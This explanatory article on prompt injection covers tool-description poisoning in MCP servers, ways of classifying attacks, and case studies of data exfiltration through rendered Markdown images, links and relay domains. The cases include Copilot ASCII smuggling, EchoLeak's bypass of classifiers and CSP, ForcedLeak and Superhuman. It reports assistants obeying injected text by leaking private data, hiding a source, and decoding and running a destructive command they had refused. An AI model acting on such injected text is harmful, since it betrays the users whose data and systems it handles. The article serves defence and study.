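# What a prompt injection can achieve: rendered links, encodings, calls to other tools, and trust in tool servers

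## How text that an assistant reads can become an instruction

Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that a language model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or the developer. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise an email. Most of the email is an ordinary question about an invoice, but one line near the end is addressed to the assistant, with instructions to skip the summary, look up another message in the mailbox and copy part of it into the answer. The assistant may follow this injected instruction. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a survey of exploits against commercial products, describes a mild real case in which an email's text made Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise it, and mentions no fix.

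### One stream of text

A language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from its context, which is all the text it has received so far, whoever wrote it. The email assistant's context is a single stream containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the email. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is outside material such as documents, web pages and tool results. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on. The attacker looks for a text x, to put in u or d, that maximises the probability of a response meeting the attacker's objective. This is a probability because the same model can answer the same context differently on different runs, so a text that works one time in ten can be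 enough for an attacker who can send a hundred emails.

Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, which has a known fix. A program that builds a database query by pasting a visitor's input into a command lets the visitor write part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wanted the same separation in language models, with instructions in one parameter and data in another, but by April 2023 had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the difficulty to the model having no separate internal categories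 for data and instructions, since "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers use role tags, special markers in the model's input, to label each stretch of text as system, user, tool and so on, and model makers train their models to give the labels different weight. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's order, from highest priority to lowest, as system, developer, user, tool. The rule starts with the set of all possible responses and goes down the order. Each role's instructions narrow the set to the responses that satisfy them, unless that would leave none, in which case the model should ignore the conflicting instruction and keep the set as it was. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

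Taken literally, this rule lets a model follow an instruction in a tool result as long as it contradicts nothing above it. A user who asked for a summary probably never said whether it should end with a link, so an instruction to add one would not contradict the request. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) states a stricter ideal, that a model should take in what tools return but never obey it.

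Guo and colleagues trained a model to follow the order of priority by having another model write low-priority messages that conflicted with higher-priority ones, and revise them after each failure. A short program graded the responses, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that followed the order. For OpenAI's small model GPT-5-Mini, the share of human red-teamers' attacks that it withstood rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, and its average over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the improvement was on kinds of attack that the training had not included. The model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%. Roughly one in eight of the red-teamers' attacks still succeeded, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for a parameterised query.

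Ye and colleagues suggest that things go wrong because the model infers a passage's role from its style, with almost no regard to its tags. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in each of five role tags, so that the probes could learn only from the tags. They then tested them on a short conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with all the tags removed. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

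That detailed experiment used one fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the pattern held in the others they tried. A separate test linked the pattern to actual attacks on agents, which are language models run in software that lets them take several steps and use tools. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly memorise known attacks. Guo and colleagues' gains on unfamiliar attacks suggest that this conclusion may be too pessimistic about training. Either way, the model's separation of instructions from data is a learned habit that nothing in its architecture enforces.

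### From written text to an action

The model does nothing except write text. Everything else is the work of the client, the application that runs the model, shows its output and carries out its tool calls. A tool is a function that the model can ask this software to run, such as sending an email or reading a file. An answer comes about like this:

1. The client assembles the context and sends it to the model.
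2. The model writes text. This may be prose for the user, or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. In the example from ByteByteGo's *Connecting LLMs to the Real World*, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the model writes the name of a weather function with "Tokyo" as the location.
3. The client displays the prose, or runs the tool. Here it calls a real weather service.
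4. The tool's result goes into the context as a new message, and the model writes again. The loop can run for many rounds before the user sees a final answer.

Outside text can enter a conversation at the start, as an attached document, or in the middle, as the result of a tool call that the model requested. It can then remain alongside the user's request in every later round.

Every harm from an injection also depends on what other software does with the model's text. A web address in a reply is just a string of characters until the client turns it into a link or fetches an image from it. A request to forward an email has no effect if the client has no email tool or the user declines the request. Even a false summary does harm only if a client displays it and a reader believes it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar path, in which the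 attacker plants text, the application retrieves it while serving a user, and the affected model then acts through its tools or influences the user directly.

David C regards the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can trick into misusing it. On this view, developers should focus on the system around the model and assume that a successful injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. This is a sensible upper bound for planning, though many actual injections do much less damage because the client may check, refuse or ask before it acts.

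### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

A client can get tools from a tool server, a program often run by someone other than the client's developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard that clients use to discover and call these tools. According to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*, MCP originated at Anthropic, which donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation. MCP has spread fast, and its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' announcement of the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026).

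Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the standard, describes the messages that the client and server exchange. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server replies with each tool's name, an explanation in ordinary language and a list of parameters, which together make up the tool description. For example, a weather tool's description might include a sentence saying that it gets the current weather for a location, and one parameter for the city or postcode. When the model requests the tool, the client sends the server the name and the arguments, then passes the model whatever the server returns.

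Between the list and the first call there is a step that matters a good deal for security. The model cannot choose a tool that it has not read about, so the client places the descriptions in the context. As Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains, the application gathers the tools of all connected servers into one registry for the model, although clients with many servers can load descriptions only as the need arises. (MCP's own documents call the application the "host" and keep "client" for the connector inside it. Ordinary usage calls the whole thing the client.)

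A tool server thus writes into the context twice, once in the tool's description and once in its result. *MCP*, a 2025 post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, concentrates on the description. Rehberger got Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to output the part of its system prompt that lists tools, and found the servers' titles, descriptions and parameter names there. Connecting a server was enough to put its text in front of the model, even if nobody used the tool. This makes it possible to put instructions to the model in a tool description, which is called tool poisoning.

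In a ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from vendors' documents, a developer's own tool definitions carry high authority, while tool descriptions that arrive through MCP carry none, the same as a web page. Yet Claude Desktop put those descriptions inside the system prompt, the part of the context that a model learns to obey. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer authority from a text's style and position as much as from its origin. If so, a stranger's text in the system prompt has more influence than the vendors intended.

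The standard does not close this gap. The previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), tells implementers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The current chapter on tools says that a human should always be able to refuse a call, but "should" marks a recommendation in the standard, so a client can ignore it and still comply. Also, by the time a user can refuse a call, the tool's description is already in the context.

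### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In May 2022 the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". That September, Riley Goodside showed publicly that a sentence submitted for translation could make the model GPT-3 print a taunt instead of translating it. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with SQL injection.

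Goodside's example was a direct injection, in which the person typing into the application tries to subvert it. This usually harms the developer, whose instructions leak or stop working. In an indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in material that the assistant reads for its user, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. The attacker does not use the application, and the victim is typically the user, who may have done nothing unusual. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. One of their examples was Microsoft's Bing Chat sidebar, which could read the page open in the browser and followed instructions on it that the visitor could not see. They wrote that effective mitigations were lacking. David C gives a more everyday example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it.

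The line between direct and indirect injection is not always clear. Greshake and colleagues also describe attackers who trick people into copying text from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections by where the text sits in the context, which makes pasted text direct because it arrives in the user's message. For the person who pasted it, though, the situation is much closer to an indirect injection, since someone else wrote the words.

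Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. People often use the word interchangeably with prompt injection, but Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its method, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of a developer or user. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules. Getting forbidden content from a model with no system prompt and no other user is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override. One text can do both. The difference matters for defence because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is little help when the injected instruction is to forward an email, which the assistant legitimately does every day.

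### Rehberger's claim about tool servers

Embrace The Red tested what a tool description alone could do, using a harmless server whose single tool returned a message of the day. Rehberger added a request to the description to tell a joke in a pirate's voice first and then not run the tool. Claude told the joke and never called the tool. A patch could not simply remove the cause, because a model has to read descriptions to choose among tools. Rehberger concluded more broadly that "an attacker can invoke other tools, use different encoding schemes, try to render links". The post therefore says the core of the threat model is that "you have to trust the server with tools", and it recommends using trusted servers and inspecting what they supply.

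The claim conflates what a model can write with what a client will then do. A model may well follow a server's instruction to write a call to somebody else's tool, an encoded string or a link. The client determines whether the call runs, whether anything decodes the string and whether the link carries data anywhere. The version of Claude Desktop that Rehberger tested asked for the user's permission before each call to an outside tool, but not before using Anthropic's built-in tools, such as search. How far a user has to trust a tool server therefore depends on such details, which differ between clients.

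## Ways of classifying what an attacker wants and how it is done

Rehberger's warning about tool servers mentions methods, namely calls to other tools, encodings and links, but does not specify what an attacker would use them for. Published classifications often mix methods with goals. Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes for sorting prompt injections and jailbreaks. Just over half (779) related to how attackers word their text. The other 709 dealt with something else, such as where the text arrives or what the attacker gains.

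### Delivery, construction, goal and means

Delivery is how the planted text reaches the model, for example in an email, a web page or a tool description. Construction is how the attacker words the text to make the model follow it. The goal is what the attacker gains, such as a copy of a private message. The means is the link, encoding or tool call used to achieve the goal.

Damianakis and Psounis separate the first three of these, and also how the attacker found the wording (for example, by hand or with a program that tries thousands of variants). They have no separate category for means, and they count a leak through an image's web address as a delivery trick, like instructions hidden in a page's code. But the leak should have its own name, because it sends the user's data out rather than bringing the attacker's text in, and a filter on incoming text doesn't stop it.

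Goals and means are easy to confuse because the result of one step is often needed for the next. A rough test is whether the attacker would accept a substitute. An attacker who wants a login code would accept it through a link or in an email but would have no use for an email without it, so the code is the goal and the link or email is a means.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot case

In early 2024 Rehberger found a way to steal messages through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* sets out the steps:

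1. The attacker sends the victim an email that contains instructions for Copilot. A shared document would also work.
2. The victim asks Copilot about the email, for example for its key points.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and searches the mailbox for another message, without asking the victim first. In the demonstrations it retrieved sales figures and login codes for the messaging service Slack.
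4. Copilot rewrites that message in special characters that mirror ordinary letters but that most web applications do not display. It adds them to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
5. Copilot shows the victim an ordinary-looking link and a reminder to click it.
6. The victim clicks. The browser requests the whole address, including the invisible part, and the attacker decodes what the server receives.

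The delivery here is an email. The construction is mostly plain orders, which take effect when the user asks for key points, plus a worked example of the encoding for the model to imitate. The goal is the content of a private message, and the means are a mailbox search, an encoding and a link. The search retrieves a message that was not already in the context, and the link carries its content beyond the victim's own screen. The encoding is less essential, since a link with the login code in readable form would leak it just as well, but a victim might notice the code and not click.

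Rehberger used a clickable link because Microsoft had fixed an easier method the year before. Bing Chat used to load images automatically, which let an attacker extract data without the victim clicking anything (a zero-click attack). The new attack had the same kind of goal but was one-click, meaning the victim had to click a link.

Microsoft's handling of Rehberger's reports shows how judging a means by itself can understate its danger. Rehberger reported the invisible characters on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. On 10 February Rehberger sent a demonstration of the whole chain, which used the same characters, and Microsoft opened a case three days later.

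By 2 July the attack no longer worked. Rehberger dates the fix to July, and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024) reported it as patched in August, when the details came out. Microsoft did not answer Rehberger's question about what it had changed, but Copilot had apparently stopped rendering links. Prompt injection was still possible. If that is right, Microsoft removed a means and left the delivery and the construction unchanged.

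### Classifications by harm

Greshake and colleagues sort by threat, because they expected techniques to change faster than the harms. They have six threats:

- information gathering, such as theft of personal data
- fraud, such as sending users to a fake login page
- intrusion, meaning control over the victim's assistant or system
- malware, including injections that copy themselves to other users
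- manipulated content, such as a false summary
- loss of availability, where the assistant refuses, fails or slows down.

They list delivery methods and targets separately. The Copilot case would count as information gathering. Most of the six are goals in the sense used here, but intrusion fits less well, since an attacker usually wants control of a system to do something else on it. A malicious link could count as fraud, malware or information gathering, depending on where it leads and what it carries.

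Rehberger's survey classifies attacks by what the victim loses, using an older division from information security. Confidentiality is lost when private data gets out, integrity when someone improperly alters information, and availability when a service stops being usable. Security teams already organise their policies around these three properties, which is an advantage, but some of the placements are odd. Invisible characters are listed under integrity and again under confidentiality, for the Copilot case. A demonstration in which a web page got Anthropic's Claude to download and run malware is under confidentiality, though whoever runs programs on a computer can usually also alter or delete its files. The same technique can cause more than one kind of loss, so a scheme based on losses has to repeat it or choose one category for it.

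NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by nearly the same three properties plus misuse, then by what the attacker must control. It lists some attacks several times because one technique can serve different goals. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the top three risks in the 2026 ranking by OWASP, a security non-profit, are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. All three would fit the Copilot case.

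### Classification by construction

Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request fixed and vary everything else in the text that might make a model comply. In their running example, the attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. The attacker can change six things:

- the instruction itself, for example by adding that it cancels earlier ones
- its apparent source, by imitating the format of a system message
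- its legibility, by encoding or translating it
- the reason to comply, by claiming to be the user's boss
- the situation, by presenting the exchange as a game or a story
- the form of the response, by forbidding a refusal or dictating the first words.

One text can use several of these six techniques at once. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that the attacker had manipulated the instruction itself in every one, but never with more than three of the six techniques. They add that in many of the incidents the decisive trick was in the delivery, which for them includes leaks through images. Classifying an injection by its construction therefore helps explain why a model obeyed, and is useful to anyone training a model or a filter. But it gives little idea of the damage, because the same six versions of the request would exist whether or not the assistant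 could send email.

### Classification by stage

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, sort by the order of events. A kill chain is a security model that divides an intrusion into stages, so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. They use seven:

1. Initial access, when the attacker's text enters the context.
2. Privilege escalation, when it gets the model past a restriction that would have blocked the request.
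3. Reconnaissance, when the model looks for useful data and tools.
4. Persistence, when the text survives into later sessions.
5. Command and control, when the assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement, when the attack spreads to other users or programs.
7. Actions on objective, such as theft or an unauthorised payment.

Delivery and construction mostly belong to the first two stages and the goal to the last. Attackers can skip or merge stages, and Brodt and colleagues call the chain a tool for structured thinking rather than a rigid taxonomy.

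They applied it to 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. In their abstract, they write that at least 21 of these passed through four or more stages, but in their introduction they write at least 15. Their breakdown by period gives 22, of which 13 had four stages and nine had five, and counting the cases they list also gives 22. Fifteen of these are from 2025 and January 2026, which may be where the lower figure came from. No case had more than five stages.

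The share rose steeply in this sample, from none of three cases in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since. But the researchers chose prominent cases, and the 2023 figure rests on only three.

The count also depends on generous definitions. Brodt and colleagues give the Copilot case four stages. They count the automatic mailbox search as privilege escalation, though Copilot searches the mailbox for its users anyway, and they acknowledge that initial access may be enough when the model would normally perform the requested action. They count the email as persistent because it stays in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again. Nine of the 36 cases have only this kind of persistence. Without it, five of the nine would drop to three stages, and the total would fall from 22 to 17. That would still be nearly half the cases, enough to support the main point that many attacks have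 several steps and a defender has more than one chance to stop them.

### Nine dimensions and one invoice

All these schemes can classify an attack with little attention to what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that handles it. It uses nine dimensions with two values each. Each dimension had to capture something the others did not, and changing its value had to make a difference to defences.

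Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a $500 invoice in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The instruction can vary as follows.

| Dimension | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | The invoice comes from a stranger, whose mail the system distrusts | It comes from a colleague, whose mail the system trusts |
| Fragmentation | The invoice contains the whole instruction | The invoice contains half, and an attached delivery note the rest |
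| Presentation visibility | The instruction appears among the payment terms | It sits in a part of the file that the viewer does not show |
| Instruction interpretability | It is in plain English | A reader would have to decode it |
| Conditionality | Send the invoice to the attacker | Send it only if the user asks to pay it |
| Agent state modification | Send this invoice | Save a rule to send every future invoice |
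| Topic relation | Replace the summary with an unrelated advertisement | Report a lower total |
| Intended effect | Pay the invoice, which adds an action | Report $50 instead of $500, which changes only the content |
| Original-task completion | Give a false summary | Give a correct summary and also send the attacker a copy |

Nine two-way choices give 512 (2⁹) combinations, and Chang and colleagues wrote an example of each for an email assistant. The labels describe what the attacker intended, so they stay the same even if the model carries out the attack incorrectly.

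These differences affect which defences work. Some systems fix the assistant's list of actions before it reads the invoice. This blocks the unrequested payment but not the false total, because reporting a total was always part of the plan. Deleting the invoice removes a one-off instruction but not a stored rule, which may come back later as part of the assistant's own trusted memory. An attack can also pass checks on both which tools the assistant used and whether it did the job. If the user had asked the assistant to email a report to a supervisor, an injected instruction could add the attacker as a second recipient. The assistant would still have used only the expected email tool, and the supervisor would still have received the report.

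The scheme's eighth dimension separates added actions from altered content, but no dimension records whether the data leaves through a link, an image or an email. A developer deciding whether to stop an assistant from displaying links would need to know that as well. Chang and colleagues do not claim that their nine dimensions are exhaustive.

### When the same sentence is not an attack

Chang and colleagues' simplest example is a document that contains a request to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the assistant should treat that request as part of the document's content. If the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, it should send the report. Only the user's request differs between the two cases, while the delivery, wording and tool call are the same, so a filter that checks only the document cannot reliably distinguish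 them.

An attack is harder to identify when the user has authorised some of what a document asks for. In one published case, a user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, and one step was a destructive command. Claude refused the command in plain form but decoded and ran it when the attacker had encoded it. Chang and colleagues mention no fix. They label the attack as on-topic and as preserving the user's task, since the command was presented as part of the setup. The user had agreed to the setup but surely not to the damage. Deciding that this was an attack requires judging what the user would have wanted, because the literal request does not settle it.

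A false invoice can also do harm without containing any instructions. If a fraudster puts their own account number on an invoice and the user tells the assistant to pay it, the money goes to the fraudster. This is ordinary fraud rather than prompt injection. A human clerk could make the same mistake, and a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still make the payment.

Other boundaries between categories are set by convention. Damianakis and Psounis classify an instruction written in invisible characters as construction, because the characters themselves reach the model in altered form, but they classify an instruction hidden in a web-page comment as delivery. Chang and colleagues label both instructions as hidden and as directly readable once revealed. Counts of "obfuscated" attacks from the two papers would therefore not be comparable, though neither choice is wrong.

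### Open-ended goals and countable routes

A developer might reasonably doubt the value of any list of attacker goals, because someone who checked an assistant against every known goal could still miss a new one. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes its list of outcomes as "including but not limited to" the ones it names, and Greshake and colleagues say their demonstrations are not exhaustive. Attackers also do not have to work out the details. In one of Greshake and colleagues' tests, the planted text asked Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat chatted about the user's work as a journalist, then made up an exclusive online community and offered a link to join it, with a code based on the user's name. Nobody had scripted the community, and the paper reports no fix.

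A developer can list the routes by which an attack takes effect without guessing what attackers want, because a particular client does only a limited number of things with the model's text. It may display links, load images, save memories and run certain tools. The list can include every outbound channel (any route by which the assistant's output or actions can reach an attacker). Brodt and colleagues note that the capabilities of the compromised application limit how severe the outcome can be. Chang and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out whole categories. For example, no injection can leave a stored rule in a system that keeps nothing between sessions. Similarly, an assistant that shows its summaries as plain text, with no links, images, tools or memory, can give a false summary or refuse to give one, but it cannot search a mailbox for login codes.

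I think this is the right answer to the doubt, though such a list is easy to get wrong.

Parts of an attack can happen outside the application. In a case that Chang and colleagues describe, a command-line assistant read a spreadsheet containing a planted instruction and printed customer data inside a sequence of control characters. The macOS Terminal interpreted the sequence and sent the data in a network request, without the assistant calling a tool to send it. Rehberger recommends that such assistants convert control characters into visible text before printing them.

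A very general tool gets a single entry on the list, such as "can run commands", even though it can do almost anything the user's account allows. The list also goes out of date whenever the user connects another tool server.

An injection can also work by deceiving the user who reads the answer. In June 2023, Rehberger reported to Google that text planted in a document could make the writing assistant in Google Docs produce a scam message with a phone number to call. The attack needed no link or tool, but it worked only if the user believed the message. The problem was still unresolved when Rehberger's survey came out in December 2024.

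## Links and images that carry data out when displayed

A leak through a web address, unlike a scam message, can work without the user noticing anything, because whoever runs a website sees the full address in every request browsers send to it. An address names the site, then usually a page or file, and may end with a question mark and extra text, which ordinary sites use for things like search terms. Suppose a browser requests a picture from an attacker's site, and the text after the question mark is 482913, a login code from the user's email. The site's server receives the code with the request and can log it, even if the picture doesn't exist and the server replies with an error.

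An assistant can therefore leak data without any tool for sending messages, as long as something requests an address that the assistant has written.

### From Markdown to a request

Chat assistants usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple text format. A Markdown link is a label in square brackets followed by an address in round brackets, and an exclamation mark in front turns it into an image. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains how such an image leaks data:

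1. An injected instruction makes the model write a Markdown image whose address is on the attacker's server and ends with the private data.
2. The client converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages. The result is an ordinary image tag with the same address.
3. The browser comes to the tag while drawing the page and requests the address, as it would for any picture.
4. The attacker reads the data in the server's log.

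After the first step, this is just how web pages have always displayed pictures.

Rehberger's demonstration used text on a web page that a commenter or an advertiser could have added. Bing Chat read the page, carried on normally for a couple of turns, and then wrote an image whose address contained a short summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from further down the page.

### Who sends the request

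With an embedded image, nobody has to do anything, since the browser loads it as soon as the answer appears.

Messaging services such as Slack, Discord and Telegram can fetch the page behind a plain link to show its title and a picture, which is called a link preview or unfurling. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passed on Rehberger's warning that this request would leak any private data that an assistant had put in the address. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, found that OpenClaw, an agent that people can talk to through such applications, was exposed to this leak on Telegram with the default settings.

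The remedy is to switch off link previews. OpenClaw has a setting for this, and Slack lets an application turn them off for the messages it posts. The user loses a thumbnail but can still click the link. But the agent's developer has to know how the messaging application handles links, because an answer that is harmless in one application can leak data in another. PromptArmor mentions no change to OpenClaw's default.

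When a link is clickable but not previewed, the request is sent only when the user clicks. The 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot worked this way, and so did one on Slack AI, an assistant that searches a company's Slack messages. Willison describes how an attacker could post an instruction in a public channel and wait for a colleague to ask Slack AI for a password-like key kept in a private channel. Slack AI would then show an error message with a link to log in again, and the link's address would contain the key. Slack replied that all members are meant to be able to search public channels. That explained why Slack AI could find the attacker's message, but not why a private key should end up in a link. Willison's account mentions no fix, but it dates from the day the attack became public in August 2024.

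### Three years of the same fault

In April 2023, Roman Samoilenko described an attack that leaked ChatGPT chat data through an image. A website added an instruction to any text that visitors copied from it. When a visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the answer included a one-pixel image with chat data in its address. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) reports that OpenAI began to mitigate the problem in December 2023.

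Microsoft was quicker with Bing Chat. Rehberger reported the leak on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it. The part of the fix that Rehberger could see was a Content Security Policy (CSP), a web page's rule for which sites the browser may load images and other resources from. Bing Chat's policy now permitted only a few Bing addresses, so the browser refused to request images from anywhere else.

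The fault has kept appearing in new products. Willison records it in Mistral's Le Chat, Anthropic's Claude application for iPhones, and GitLab's coding assistant Duo. Mistral has since restricted images in Le Chat, Anthropic fixed the iPhone application in December 2024, and GitLab now allows links and images only from trusted domains. As the iPhone case shows, a CSP protects a web page, so an application that draws its own images needs its own check.

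Blocking all external images is the simplest of these fixes, and most assistants lose little by it because they can still show images hosted by their developers. A CSP is a useful second barrier because the browser enforces it regardless of the model's output. However, it doesn't protect against links that the user clicks, and its effectiveness depends on which sites it permits.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions by searching the user's mail, files and chats and adding what it finds to its context. Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can send an employee an email that Copilot may later retrieve. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security got past four of Microsoft's defences with one email.

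Microsoft's first defence was a classifier meant to catch injections before they reached the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were addressing the employee, without mentioning Copilot or AI, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia adds that a good classifier would need many realistic examples, which are scarce.

Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed Markdown links that put the label in the text and the address on a separate line. It also missed images written this way, so the attack no longer needed the victim to click.

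The CSP still stopped the browser from loading an image from the attacker's server. The researchers searched the permitted sites, most of them Microsoft's own, for one that would pass a request on. They found a function in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, that would fetch an outside address, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A function in Microsoft Teams did the same without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the CSP allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the secret.

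The last obstacle was that Copilot cites its sources, which might have led the user to a strange email. The email included a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed it.

The attack works only if Copilot retrieves the email. The researchers therefore repeated the instructions under headings on common office topics, such as starting a job or taking leave, so that a question on any of them might bring the email up. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but gives no success rate. In the injected instruction, the researchers asked for the most sensitive information in the context, which could include earlier messages in the chat and any files Copilot had fetched.

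According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft made the first repairs in April and the full fix in May. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. Nobody has found evidence of an attacker using EchoLeak, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

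Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack of its kind on a major AI product. The Bing Chat leak had not needed a click either, but Ravia says that in earlier attacks, either the victim had to point the chatbot at the malicious material or the attacker could take only very limited data. An EchoLeak victim could be asking about something unrelated. This made the attack more dangerous, but the data left in a familiar way, and Willison treated the case as an extended variant of a known attack.

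Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against each step of the chain. They expect four of them to stop the automatic leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict CSP, human approval and a "signed" image proxy. They expect that labelling outside text as untrusted would fail. The ratings are informed guesses, since the two ran no experiments, and at least one conflicts with their text. In the table, they mark a rule that Copilot should answer from internal material by default as failing to stop the leak. In the text, they argue that EchoLeak could not work if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text seems right, because the model cannot follow instructions in an email that never enters its context.

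An image proxy is a server that fetches pictures on the client's behalf, which hides the user's network address from outside sites. Signing matters because a proxy that fetches any address it receives still sends the secret in that address to the attacker. The Teams function behaved much like this kind of proxy. With a signed proxy, the application attaches a code to each address it has approved, and the proxy refuses the rest. This helps only if the application does not approve addresses that the model has made up.

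### Permitted sites that pass data on

Google's chatbot Bard had a leak through a permitted site in 2023, before EchoLeak. Bard could load images only from Google's own domain. Willison explains in *Hacking Google Bard* that anyone can run a small program on that domain with a Google service called Apps Script, and that such a program can record whatever it receives. Google said it had fixed the problem.

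ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce, a platform for AI agents from the business-software company Salesforce. The attacker filled in a company's website form for prospective customers and hid instructions in the description field. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent also looked up other customers' details and put them in an image address. The address used an expired Salesforce domain that the CSP still permitted. According to The Hacker News (2025), the domain was on sale for as little as $5. Researchers at the security company Noma bought it and received the data.

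According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce's main fix took effect on 8 September. Salesforce took back the domain and corrected its policy. It also began to check the addresses in its agents' output against a list of trusted ones, so that a bad address should never reach the browser. This is an improvement because it covers links as well as images, but someone has to keep this list up to date too.

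The email application Superhuman had a CSP that allowed images from Google Docs, and Google Forms runs on the same domain. By design, a form's owner can create an address that contains the answers, and requesting that address submits the form. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack in which the user asked for a summary of recent mail and one unopened email contained an injected instruction. The assistant wrote an "image" whose address contained text from other emails, and loading it submitted that text to the attacker's form. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

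PromptArmor reported this on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday 8 December, deployed a first patch the next day and kept making repairs until 11 January 2026. A few months later, the same trick with a Google form worked against OpenAI's Codex, which had just expanded from a coding assistant into a more general agent. According to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, the company reported the Codex flaw on 21 April 2026 and OpenAI has fixed it.

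A CSP entry for a site such as Google Docs permits requests to that site regardless of what the site does with them. The site may record them, forward them or come under new ownership. Reddy and Gujral recommend permitting only the application's own sites and avoiding wildcards, which allow every subdomain of a site. The advice on wildcards is probably the more useful part. The Teams address in EchoLeak belonged to Microsoft, and it was allowed because the list permitted every subdomain of Teams. The safest entry is a domain that only stores the company's own pictures.

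### SearchLeak and checks that run too late

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes an attack that reused a weakness visible in the EchoLeak report. The CSP list that Ravia had published a year earlier permitted every Bing address as well as every Teams one. Bing's feature for finding pictures similar to one on the web has Bing's servers fetch whatever address the user gives. The attack used this feature as a relay, much as Aim had used Teams.

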